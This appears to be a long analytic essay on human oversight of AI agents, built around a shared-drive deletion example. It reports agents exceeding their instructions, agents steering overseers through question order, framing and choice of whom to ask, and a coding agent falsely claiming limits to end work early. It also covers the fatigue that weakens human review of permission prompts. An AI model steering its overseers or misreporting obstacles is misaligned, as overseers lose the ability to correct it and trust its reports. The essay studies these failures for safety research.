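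Zhang and colleagues tested stronger models on 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. *SNARE* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports a rate of 19.51%. Both tests deliberately create situations where agents are likely to overstep, so the figures are better for comparing conditions than for estimating rates in everyday use. In Zhang's study, giving the models more time to reason made no overall difference (19.3% with little reasoning and 19.1% with more). Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, compared with 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions, so training agents to resist attackers won't be enough.

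Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues controlled for the model, the software around it, the amount of reasoning and the type of task. This is some of the most direct evidence that asking helps, but it is a correlation, and agents may ask more in situations where they would have been careful anyway. The simulated user also refused every out-of-bounds proposal the agents put to it, whereas a real manager might have approved some.

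People who use agents seem to notice overstepping more than needless questions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, counts 498 cases of agents going beyond the task, 276 of agents taking consequential steps without asking, and only 81 of agents asking when they should have kept working. The difference may partly reflect how rarely today's agents ask. People who had to answer a question before every deletion would probably complain more about the questions.

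## Whether the AI steers the outcome by choosing the questions

Suppose the agent asks before every deletion, and the data manager answers each question honestly. The agent can still steer the result through its choice of questions, their order and their wording. It can do this without lying or aiming for a particular result.

### Three options and two questions

The group could move the old microscope videos to a cheap archive, delete them, or compress them and leave them on the drive. The manager cares about three things:

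| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space gained | Archive (all of it, today) | Delete (all of it, once the trash empties in 30 days) | Compress (about half) |
| Cost | Delete (nothing) | Compress (some computing time) | Archive (a monthly fee) |
| Getting a video back | Compress (at once) | Archive (a day's wait) | Delete (impossible after 30 days) |

When comparing two options, the manager picks whichever is better on two of the three criteria. The manager therefore prefers archiving to deleting, deleting to compressing, and compressing to archiving. These preferences form a cycle, so no option is best. The agent asks the manager to choose between two of the options, and then between the winner and the third.

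| First question | Answer | Second question | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive or delete? | Archive | Archive or compress? | Compress |
| Delete or compress? | Delete | Delete or archive? | Archive |
| Compress or archive? | Compress | Compress or delete? | Delete |

The option left out of the first question always wins, so an agent can get the videos deleted by first asking whether the manager would rather compress or archive them.

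Real people sometimes have cyclic preferences like these. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, used experimental evidence to argue that in many economic situations no utility scale can represent a person's preferences, because a scale can't contain a cycle. People usually want to revise such preferences once they notice them. But two questions cover only two of the three pairs, and the manager would need to consider the third to notice the cycle.

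If the manager has a settled ranking and every option comes up, the top option wins regardless of the order of the questions. A choice between keeping and deleting one file can't produce a cycle of preferences, since it has only two options.

### Agenda control

If the three criteria were three colleagues voting by majority, voting theorists would call this a Condorcet cycle. They call the power to choose the options and their order agenda control. When proposals differ in two or more respects, there is almost never one that beats all the others. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that without one, whoever controls the agenda can arrange a chain of majority votes that leads from any proposal to any other.

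Suppose three members of the research group vote on how many months to keep raw data and how many dollars a month to spend on storage. Ana's ideal is 30 months and 30 dollars, Ben's is 70 and 30, and Chloe's is 30 and 70. Each votes for the proposal closer to their own ideal.

| Proposal (months, dollars) | Distance from Ana's ideal | Distance from Ben's | Distance from Chloe's | Who prefers it to the previous proposal |
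|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40 | 14.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | (starting point) |
| 59, 59 | 41.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | Ben and Chloe |
| 2, 59 | 40.3 | 73.9 | 30.1 | Ana and Chloe |
| 2, 2 | 39.6 | 73.5 | 73.5 | Ana and Ben |
| 97, 97 | 94.8 | 72.2 | 72.2 | Ben and Chloe |

After four majority votes, all three members are much further from what they want than when they started. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), also by McKelvey, extends the result to almost any smoothly varying preferences, provided no two voters' preferences match locally. It also confirms that an agenda can end at an outcome everyone likes less than some alternative.

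Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, explain why real committees rarely end up in such places. To steer a committee there, the person setting the agenda has to know everyone's preferences, and the voters have to act on tiny differences, such as Ben's between 73.9 and 73.5. If the whole agenda is public in advance and voters know one another's preferences, they can vote strategically. Moving far from the centre of opinion also tends to take an impractically long agenda, or proposals that swing wildly back and forth, especially when the voters nearly agree on a central compromise.

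When the existing arrangement comes up for a vote also matters a great deal. If the last vote is always between the surviving proposal and the existing arrangement, the group will unanimously reject 97 and 97 in favour of 40 and 40.

An AI could get around some of these limits more easily than a committee chair could. It may be able to predict the overseer's answers well, it can choose each question after hearing the last answer, and it doesn't get tired. But the theorem is about majority voting, so it applies to one person only if they decide roughly as the data manager does, by counting criteria, and have no overall ranking of the options.

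### The same choice in other words

Wording can change an answer even when there are only two options. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. In one group, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. A second group read the same two options described by the number of deaths, and only 22% chose the first programme, under which "400 people will die".

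The result has held up in large replications, though the effect is smaller. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) tested it along with 12 other psychological effects in 36 samples totalling 6,344 people, and found it again. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) found it among 88,181 people in 47 countries. That study used survey data described in *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* (Yamada, Ćepulić and colleagues, 2021). In those data, 66.2% chose the certain programme when the question mentioned lives saved and 36.5% when it mentioned deaths, a gap of about 30 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original study.

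Psychologists disagree about whether this is a mistake. Rachev and colleagues note that people may draw different conclusions from the two wordings about things left unstated, since "200 people will be saved" doesn't quite specify what happens to the other 400. They also found no link between how the wording affected people's choices and how well people said they followed pandemic safety measures, so an effect on a hypothetical choice may not carry over to behaviour. But the agent's situation is uncomfortably close to the experiment, because it asks the manager for a single answer and then acts on it. The manager could reply differently to "May I keep the 13,000 files people use and clear the rest?" and "May I delete 27,000 files?", though both questions are about the same 40,000 files.

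Splitting a decision into stages can also change the answer. Tversky and Kahneman offered one group a 25% chance of winning $30 or a 20% chance of winning $45, and 42% chose the $30. Another group heard about a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with nothing. Before the game began, they had to choose what they would get if they reached the second stage, either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. The overall odds were the same as for the first group, but 74% chose the $30, apparently because it felt certain.

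People also have trouble combining separate choices. In another of the experiments, people made two decisions:

- They could take $240 for certain or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000.
- They could lose $750 for certain or take a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people (73%) chose the certain gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either outcome, but only 3% chose it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another group the combined versions, everyone picked the better one. Full deference divides decisions into separate questions by design, so the agent has to put related ones back together.

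### Defaults and missing options

People also tend to accept whatever happens if they do nothing. If the agent writes "I'll delete these on Friday unless you object", silence leads to deletion, but if it writes "I'll keep these unless you approve", silence prevents it. If the manager answers one message in five, the agent's choice of default settles most of the decisions.

Even a well-chosen question can come with a poor list of answers, and if the best option is missing, people may pick the nearest one. *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) compares ways of clarifying a request before a program solves it. In one, the agent offers three options, and a simulated user has to choose the closest even if none fits. Another adds a fourth option that lets the user write a correction.

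The fourth option, a blank box, helps a manager who already knows what they want. If the agent asks only whether to delete the videos today or on Friday, a manager who wants to keep them can write that in. But the box won't remind a manager of the archive if they haven't thought of it.

### Choosing whom to ask

An agent may have a reason to exploit all this if it both learns its goal from people's answers and tries to score well by that goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies such agents. A reward function assigns a score to everything that happens in an episode. A learning process assigns each reward function a probability of being the right one, given the agent's complete history $h$ of actions and observations.

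They call a learning process uninfluenceable if some fixed rule $\eta$ connects each possible world $\mu$ to the reward functions that are right in it, so that for every reward function $R$ and history $h$,

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The right goal is then a fact about the world, and asking questions only helps the agent find out which world it is in.

A process is unriggable if the agent can't push what it learns in a chosen direction on average. Starting from any partial history $h_m$, the expected reward function

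$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi)\sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\,R$$

has to be the same for every policy $\pi$, meaning every way the agent might choose its actions. If it differs between policies, the process is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse is not always true, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions, if the set of possible worlds is large enough.

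The main example is a child who asks only one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed at, so it earns a reward of 10, while medicine earns 1.

| What the child believes | Type of process | What choosing a parent does |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | It chooses the career |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | It may change the answer, but the child can't predict how |
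| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | It makes no difference to the answer |

In the riggable case, the child asks the mother and earns 10. Suppose asking her lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. The child therefore accepts a loss by both standards in order to be judged by the easier one.

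The shared-drive agent could do the same by choosing whom to ask. If it scores better when its goal is to free space, it has a reason to ask the data manager, who is worried about the full disk, instead of the student who watches the videos, though both would answer truthfully.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents in a small grid with two parents, some money and a stethoscope. They treated the mother's answer as correct. When the agent already knew she would say "banker", it still went to ask her, because its learning process gave it that goal only after it had asked. The detour reduced its score from 9.9 to 9.5. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them and went straight for the money. Without an answer, its goal was an average of the two careers, so it scored 4.9 by its own standard but −0.1 by the correct one. A record of the agent's questions wouldn't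 reveal this second problem, because it asked none.

Making a process unriggable isn't always enough. In another example, a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this goal, so that it will aim for its own side to lose. White winning and black winning are still equally likely to be its goal, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does best to reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

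Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Full deference lets people modify it at every step. An uninfluenceable process avoids the problem, but its designers have to work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### Steering on purpose and by habit

An agent steers deliberately when it picks a question because of the answer it expects. It can also steer unintentionally through what it considers worth mentioning, as when the AI in Wentworth's picture-ranking example had no reason to point out the genocide. If an agent never mentions the archive because its notes on the drive cover only local folders, it steers the manager as much as if it had hidden the archive.

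One way to tell steering from accidental omission is to change the agent's reward while leaving the drive unchanged. If the agent stops mentioning the archive when it earns a reward for each deletion, it is probably steering towards deletion. If it leaves the archive out either way, a better checklist may help more than a different reward. Training can blur this distinction, since rewarding a model whenever people accept its work could give it a habit of asking questions that lead to acceptance.

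Steering by habit can have large effects when many people use similar systems. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that people's choices become less distinctive and less diverse when they use agents built on language models. In some conditions, the agent recommended items from a list of 150, with or without a summary of the person's tastes. Similarly, an agent could ask a thousand research groups sensible questions about their drives and, without anyone intending it, lead them all to much the same storage policy.

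### What current assistants do

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether 25 language models support people's ability to shape their own future. One of the six behaviours it measures is avoiding value manipulation. A simulated user states an unusual value, such as caring about palindromes, and faces a decision where it conflicts with an ordinary benefit like money. A model does well if it accepts the value and helps the user act on it, and badly if it pushes the user towards the ordinary benefit.

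Anthropic's models were the most supportive of human agency overall but did worst on this behaviour. This shows that an assistant can be good at asking questions and still push people towards a conventional choice. But the tests were single exchanges with simulated users, scored by other models, and all the models tested are now old. A friend might mention the money without manipulating anyone, so a low score could partly reflect ordinary advice.

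Models can also change people's minds about facts. Sturgeon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and others as evidence that language models can substantially reduce belief in conspiracy theories, a kind of belief many researchers had thought very hard to change. This use of persuasion is welcome, but the same ability might let a model talk a manager into a bad deletion.

Harmless questions can make people less careful afterwards. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as planning a trip or buying a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before getting a recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation immediately. Each person completed three tasks, and in two of them the recommendation broke a requirement that was still visible on the screen.

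| | Without questions | After questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were also more likely to accept a fault in a part of the plan the assistant had asked about (60%) than one elsewhere (43%). For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wants to install a lock themselves, then recommend one that suits their answer but takes two weeks to arrive when they need it within a week. People felt the assistant understood them better, though their general trust in it didn't differ significantly.

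The experiment can't fully separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a recommendation that fits one's answers. The combination is realistic for an overseer, and it is worrying. A manager who has just told the agent to sort the archive by project may feel understood and approve the plan without noticing that it breaks the funder's ten-year rule.

In *Ask, Don't Equip* (November 2026), Oliaro, Lee and colleagues used coding agents for long technical work, speeding up programs for graphics processors. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked its supervisor 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to accept the current state or stop. The agent claimed some limit or impossibility 126 times in its messages. An automatic check sent it back to work 59 times when it tried to finish before meeting its goal.

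Some of the claimed limits were wrong. For example, the agent said that one part of the program had reached the limit of the processor's registers, its small, fast stores for data. The person asked whether this was true, and the agent then raised that part's speed from 0.84 to about 0.95 times that of the existing program it was trying to match. If the person had accepted the limit, the work would have ended with their approval.

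Offering to stop isn't necessarily manipulation, and a person may well want the option. Oliaro and colleagues interpret the pattern as a tendency to seek closure, which would mean the agent steers out of habit. They don't show that it had learned to ask questions to avoid work. Either way, an overseer who only picked from the options offered would often have had an easy way to end the work early. The study covers one specialised kind of task, so other agents may ask different things.

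### Rules for asking

Fixed rules can stop an agent from choosing questions based on the answers it would prefer. One version of the agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* writes several candidate questions, and a judging model picks one. The judge checks that a question addresses a real ambiguity, penalises repetition, and favours the question that would narrow down the user's intent most. None of these rules refers to the agent's preferences. But the judge can't pick a question about the archive if the agent doesn't write one.

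Even a list of questions written in advance can be biased. Oliaro and colleagues collected the questions that had come up repeatedly in their work. Of these, 21 of the first 48 mentioned the existing program they were trying to match, and 13 concerned the structure of one particular calculation. They then required, among other things, that a question not contain an answer and that a measurement with ordinary tools be able to settle it. The revised list has 101 core questions, but 72 entries come only from public sources and nobody has yet tried them on an agent. A similar list for the shared drive might include "Which programs read this file?" and "Does any outside rule require us to keep it?", but its author would still have to think of the funder.

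Shuffling the options takes less effort. If the agent picks the first pair for the microscope videos at random, each of the three results has a one-in-three chance, and nobody can choose the order to get deletion. The result is still arbitrary, so it is better to ask about all three pairs, show the manager the cycle, and let them decide which criterion matters most. To avoid steering the answer through wording, the agent can describe both effects at once, as in "This keeps 13,000 files and permanently deletes 27,000." None of these changes reveals an option that the agent left out.

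### Letting someone else ask

The designers could have a second party, such as a colleague, an auditor or another AI, set the questions. This would stop the agent from choosing the parent who says "banker". But the second party will also steer the outcome, and it may share the agent's blind spots. In the study by Oliaro and colleagues, a model judge accepted the supposed register limit twice before a person questioned it.

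The overseer can also ask the questions. In the same study, every large improvement followed a question in which the person rejected a claimed limit or directed the agent to another part of the system, and none followed a message that supplied missing information. On one task, a person questioned the agent, and the agent's program ran 1.13 times as fast as the existing one. The program from an agent with more built-in tools and no human guidance reached about half the existing program's speed. Each agent was run only once, and the first had already spent two days on a related program. The person also had systems expertise, which helped them decide what to ask and when.

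Even without knowing the archive or the calibration programs, a data manager could get some of the same benefit by asking "What else could we do?" and "What would make this a mistake?" The manager has to stay suspicious of a plan that sounds reasonable, and the agent has to answer honestly.

### Judging by what the person thought before

Designers can also remove the reward for changing the manager's mind. Armstrong and colleagues propose having the agent learn from what people would have said if it had not influenced them. In their example, an envelope holds the agent's reward function. An agent that has to maximise whatever someone writes in the envelope during the next hour can write its own instructions. It gains nothing by doing this if it has to maximise what the person *would have* written had they never turned it on.

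In the grid experiments, defining the correct answer in advance as whatever the mother would say removed both the pointless visit to her and the refusal to ask. For the shared drive, designers would likewise have to decide whose answer counts, the manager's or the student's, before either speaks.

Demski's idea of judging plans by a person's present standards also removes the incentive to corrupt the judge, but both approaches must handle new facts carefully. If the agent tells the manager that a program reads the second calibration copy, it should apply the manager's earlier standards to the new fact rather than keep the earlier verdict. The agent then has to distinguish changes in what the manager knows from changes in what the manager values, and some useful conversations change both.

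### Limiting influence without neutral questions

One objection to all these remedies is that no question is neutral, because every question has to be worded somehow and every list leaves something out. Sturgeon and colleagues note that some policy experts even recommend nudging people towards particular choices.

Even a neutral question may also fail to uncover a preference, because the person may not have formed one yet. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people form preferences as well as report them. In one example, a simulated shopper wants a plain A-line dress without a hood or pockets. GPT-5.2 asks 20 questions, eight of them before it looks at the catalogue, and the shopper can't answer many of them. It finds the right dress only after describing items from the catalogue in detail, which gives the shopper new features to care about. Here the agent's influence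 helped the shopper, who would not have found the dress if the agent had avoided all influence.

The objection is right about neutrality, but it doesn't follow that every influence is equally acceptable. One way to measure steering is to take a set $Q$ of reasonable ways to ask about a decision and see how much the chance of a given result $x$ varies:

$$S = \max_{q,\,q' \in Q}\left|P(x \mid q) - P(x \mid q')\right|.$$

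For the certain programme in the disease problem, $S$ was at least 0.50 in 1981 and about 0.30 in the 2020 survey. $S$ is 1 for the videos, because the order of the questions determines the outcome, and 0 for a manager who has a settled ranking and considers every option. Someone still has to choose $Q$, but they can publish it, so the student who uses the videos can object that no version mentions the archive.

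Designers can also limit the damage without measuring anything. The agent can always finish by asking the manager to choose between the surviving option and leaving things alone, as in Feld and colleagues' account of committees. If the manager understands that last question and answers it honestly, they won't end up with an option they like less than doing nothing, though the agent could still steer them among the options they like more.

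Before an irreversible deletion, the agent could wait and ask again in different words. If the manager says yes to keeping 13,000 files but no to deleting the other 27,000, the agent doesn't have permission to delete them. It should show the manager both answers and leave the files in place until the manager chooses one.

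## How many questions people can answer well

Asking again in different words makes a permission safer but doubles the number of questions. The data manager was already short of time. Answering just once for each of the 40,000 files, at ten seconds per answer, would take 111 hours, or nearly three full working weeks.

More ambitious work would require far more evaluations. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes estimates that AI would have to evaluate plans billions or trillions of times to do enough work to matter. A person going about their day considers several plans a second. At ten seconds a plan, a billion evaluations would take one reviewer about 1,400 working years.

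Byrnes's estimate counts every plan the AI considers, including those it drops a moment later. Full deference requires asking people only about decisions above some chosen level, so the estimate rules out having people approve every thought an AI has, but not every proposal it makes. Christiano's agent avoids asking even about those decisions by predicting people's ratings. But people still have to supply real ratings to train and check a model that predicts them, and the quality of those ratings depends on how carefully people give them.

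### What people catch when an agent keeps asking

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor hired them for a coding study and gave them a test environment to work in. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run, even if the tester approved it.

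Testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An AI classifier, which reads each proposed action and either blocks it or lets it through, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one such command, so this compares different people rather than tracking the same person as they tire.

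People also added very little to the classifier. They stopped only six commands it would have allowed, so the two together would have caught 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

The 13.6% figure may not hold in other settings. The testers' own files weren't at risk, and a manager whose group could lose its data might read more carefully. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, and it doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. On the other hand, the planted commands were blatant. The second calibration copy looks like any other duplicate, so a manager would probably find it harder to catch.

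In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this suggests they approve out of habit, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe, in which case a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Reports of lost files are consistent with the experiment. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains.

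The format of an approval prompt may add to the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points to anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. The data manager never decides independently whether to delete a file, because the prompt already includes the agent's proposal.

### What a weak reviewer's answer is worth

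Take again the file that the agent is 95% sure nobody needs, with +10 for deleting an unneeded file and −100 for deleting a needed one. A perfect answer was worth 5. If the manager approves every good deletion but stops only 13.6% of the bad ones, the answer is worth

$$0.05 \times 0.136 \times 100 = 0.68.$$

If the manager stops bad deletions at the 5% rate that testers showed after 50 prompts, a question is worth 0.25. If each question takes up attention worth 2, the agent should delete the file without asking. Asking is worthwhile only if the manager stops at least 40% of bad deletions.

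Even 0.68 is a generous estimate, because it holds only if the manager never refuses a good deletion. Each such refusal loses a gain of 10, so a manager who refuses about 7% of the good deletions cancels the whole benefit.

A weak reviewer doesn't help much with less certain files either. A yes from this manager lowers the threshold for deleting a file only from 0.909 to 0.896, so asking about a file at 0.80 is a waste of time.

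### Better prompts take longer

Reviewers do better when the approval prompt gives them more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. In one of these, the user had said that an auditor could see only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file it had built earlier from raw invoice rows. The request looked fine on its own because the recipient was allowed and the file name was ordinary.

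Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The last column of the table applies their error rates to the file at 0.95.

| What the prompt showed | Median time | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.5 |
| The exact details of the action | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.9 |
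| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 12.5% | 2.2 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one sentence | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 14.2% | 2.4 |

Only the last two rows exceed 2, the value assigned to the manager's attention, and that value would presumably be higher for a question that takes twice as long. At 33 seconds each, the 40,000 files would take about 370 hours.

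Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from summarising them is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two prompts was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the summary, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The summary made no difference when the violation depended on a link across several steps, as volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either prompt. The calibration file is one such case, because the manager has to connect a program's settings to a folder and the folder to a copy.

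Even with the barest prompt, these volunteers stopped 45% of the forbidden requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. They made only 12 decisions, and half the requests were forbidden, so they had good reason to stay alert. A data manager who sees one bad deletion in a hundred doesn't have the same reason to stay alert, so I expect results from the drive to look more like Anthropic's.

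Answering more carefully also means answering fewer questions. In an hour, a reviewer could answer about 220 of the barest prompts or 108 of the summarised ones. If 5% of the requests are bad, the reviewer would stop about five bad requests with the bare prompts and about four with the summaries. But this assumes that the reviewer answers the 220th prompt as carefully as the first.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates what happens if it isn't. The simulated reviewer's chance of judging a dangerous action correctly after $\ell$ reviews is

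$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr).$$

Turan modeled a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first $C$ reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review until reliability reaches 20%. Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. With $C = 25$, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. For the three values of $C$ Turan tried, from 10 to 50, the best share of actions to send was between 64% and 72%.

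No people took part, and Turan says that the result follows from the assumed curve. The curve also assumes people do better than the evidence suggests, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% when they were fresh. But the mechanism is plausible, because a question about a harmless file uses up attention that the manager will need for a dangerous one. Even with $C = 50$, the manager would reach the 20% floor after 90 files, with 39,910 left.

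### Several agents and one person

People who use agents often run several at once. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, interviewed in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), usually has three or four coding sessions open. If five agents each ask 100 questions an hour and each answer takes ten seconds, one person can answer 360 of the 500, and the backlog grows by 140 an hour.

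In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study how agents should share one person's help. In their model, each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, the agent can search old records for it or do work that doesn't need it, and can also submit a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. While the agent waits, it can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. The model penalizes delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

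Let $p$ be the chance that the records contain the information, and $\alpha$ the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

The denominator is the probability of failing $k$ times, either because the information isn't there or because every search missed it. The numerator is the probability that the information is there, $k$ searches missed it and the next one finds it. With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the chance that the next search succeeds is 30% at first, 21% after one failure and 4% after four. An agent that keeps failing should therefore stop searching at some point and rely on the person.

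An agent should sometimes ask sooner when it has other work to do. An idle agent may as well search first, since it would otherwise just wait for the answer. A busy agent can keep working while it waits, whereas searching would delay its work. In one example, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent is given a single unit of other work. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses someone's attention.

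Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on a question's own task always puts waiting questions in the best order for a person to answer. In their example, the person is always available, and one search is enough to show whether the records contain an answer. Each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for agent A, 1 for agent B and 0.5 for agent C. The records contain the answer A needs with probability 0.75 and the answer B needs with probability 0.10. Only the person can help C.

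| Agents waiting | Expected cost if the person answers A first | If B first | If C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

When only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A. Once C joins them, the person should answer B, although nothing about A or B has changed. While the person answers B, A will probably find its own answer, so the person can turn to C next. If the person answers A first, B's search will probably fail, and B and C will both still need the person.

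Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing the same person. Across 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it reduced the total cost by 18–31% on average compared with three simple rules: ask about the most urgent task, ask in random order, or search once and then ask. It reduced the cost by only 1.1% compared with agents that planned sensibly but ignored one another. That reduction grew to 12.1% with 48 tasks, so coordination matters mainly when one person oversees a large team.

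In the model, every answer is correct, however many the person has already given, so a question can delay other agents but can't make the next answer worse. If people tire as Anthropic's figures suggest, each question can also make later answers worse, an effect the model leaves out.

The model also fits cases where an agent lacks facts better than cases where it lacks permission, because searching can't supply permission. Under full deference, every decision needs a reply from the person, so $p$ is effectively 0 for all of them. Once the agents have run out of other work, the best policy is for the person to start with the questions whose delay does the most harm, but no schedule can reduce the number of questions they have to answer.

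### How much the person and the AI have to tell each other

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies when people and AI systems can feasibly coordinate and how long it takes them. The model has $N$ participants, some human and some AI, and $M$ objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The participants succeed if, for every objective, any two of them expect scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with high probability.

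The participants are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and lose nothing in transmission. Even so, the final version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), proves that in some cases any method of communicating needs at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. The logarithm is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers it takes to pin down a score to within $\varepsilon$, and $N^2$ grows like the number of pairs of participants.

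For one pair and a tolerance of 0.01, this is about 6.6 bits per objective, ignoring constant factors. A manager could supply the 66 bits for ten objectives in a few minutes. If each of the 40,000 files were a separate objective, the manager would have to supply about 266,000 bits, or some 740 hours of yes-or-no answers at ten seconds each.

A stronger bound applies to methods in which each bit changes beliefs only by a limited amount and the participants first settle on common starting beliefs. It is on the order of

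$$M N^2\bigl(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

where $D$ is the number of possible states and $\nu$ measures how far apart the participants' beliefs are at the start. Keeping or deleting each file gives the drive $2^{40{,}000}$ possible states, so unless the manager and the agent begin with almost identical beliefs, this bound is hopelessly large. Nayebi concludes that nobody can encode all human values in an AI, and that designers should agree on a small set of objectives and concentrate their checks on the states where mistakes are most dangerous.

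This gives some support to asking as decisions arise. The manager only has to judge the states of the drive that the agent proposes, not describe every possible one. But the bound still applies, because the framework also covers agreement about which action is best. If 40,000 decisions have nothing in common, the manager has to supply information about each one. Selective deference saves questions only when the agent can learn something about other cases from one answer.

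The bounds describe the worst case, so a particular manager and agent may need fewer bits. Most files on a real drive resemble many others, and the manager doesn't have to supply all the information, because a language model has already learned much of it from human writing.

The manager and the agent can also agree and be wrong. If both believe that nobody needs the second calibration copy, they fully meet Nayebi's criterion but still delete a file that a program reads.

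### What each way of saving questions gives up

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve each action as agents carry out longer and more complex sequences. It recommends matching human decisions to an action's risk and reversibility, reviewing actions in batches, and using AI to help. It also recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable.

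**Approving plans.** One approval can cover hundreds of actions, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans. Both the size of the decision and the way it is displayed may contribute. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most informative displays accompany plans and file edits, whereas most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. By approving a plan, the manager gives up a say in whatever the agent discovers later. If the manager agrees to remove duplicates and the agent later finds the hard links, the plan doesn't settle what to do. A good plan would therefore list the discoveries that should prompt the agent to ask the manager again.

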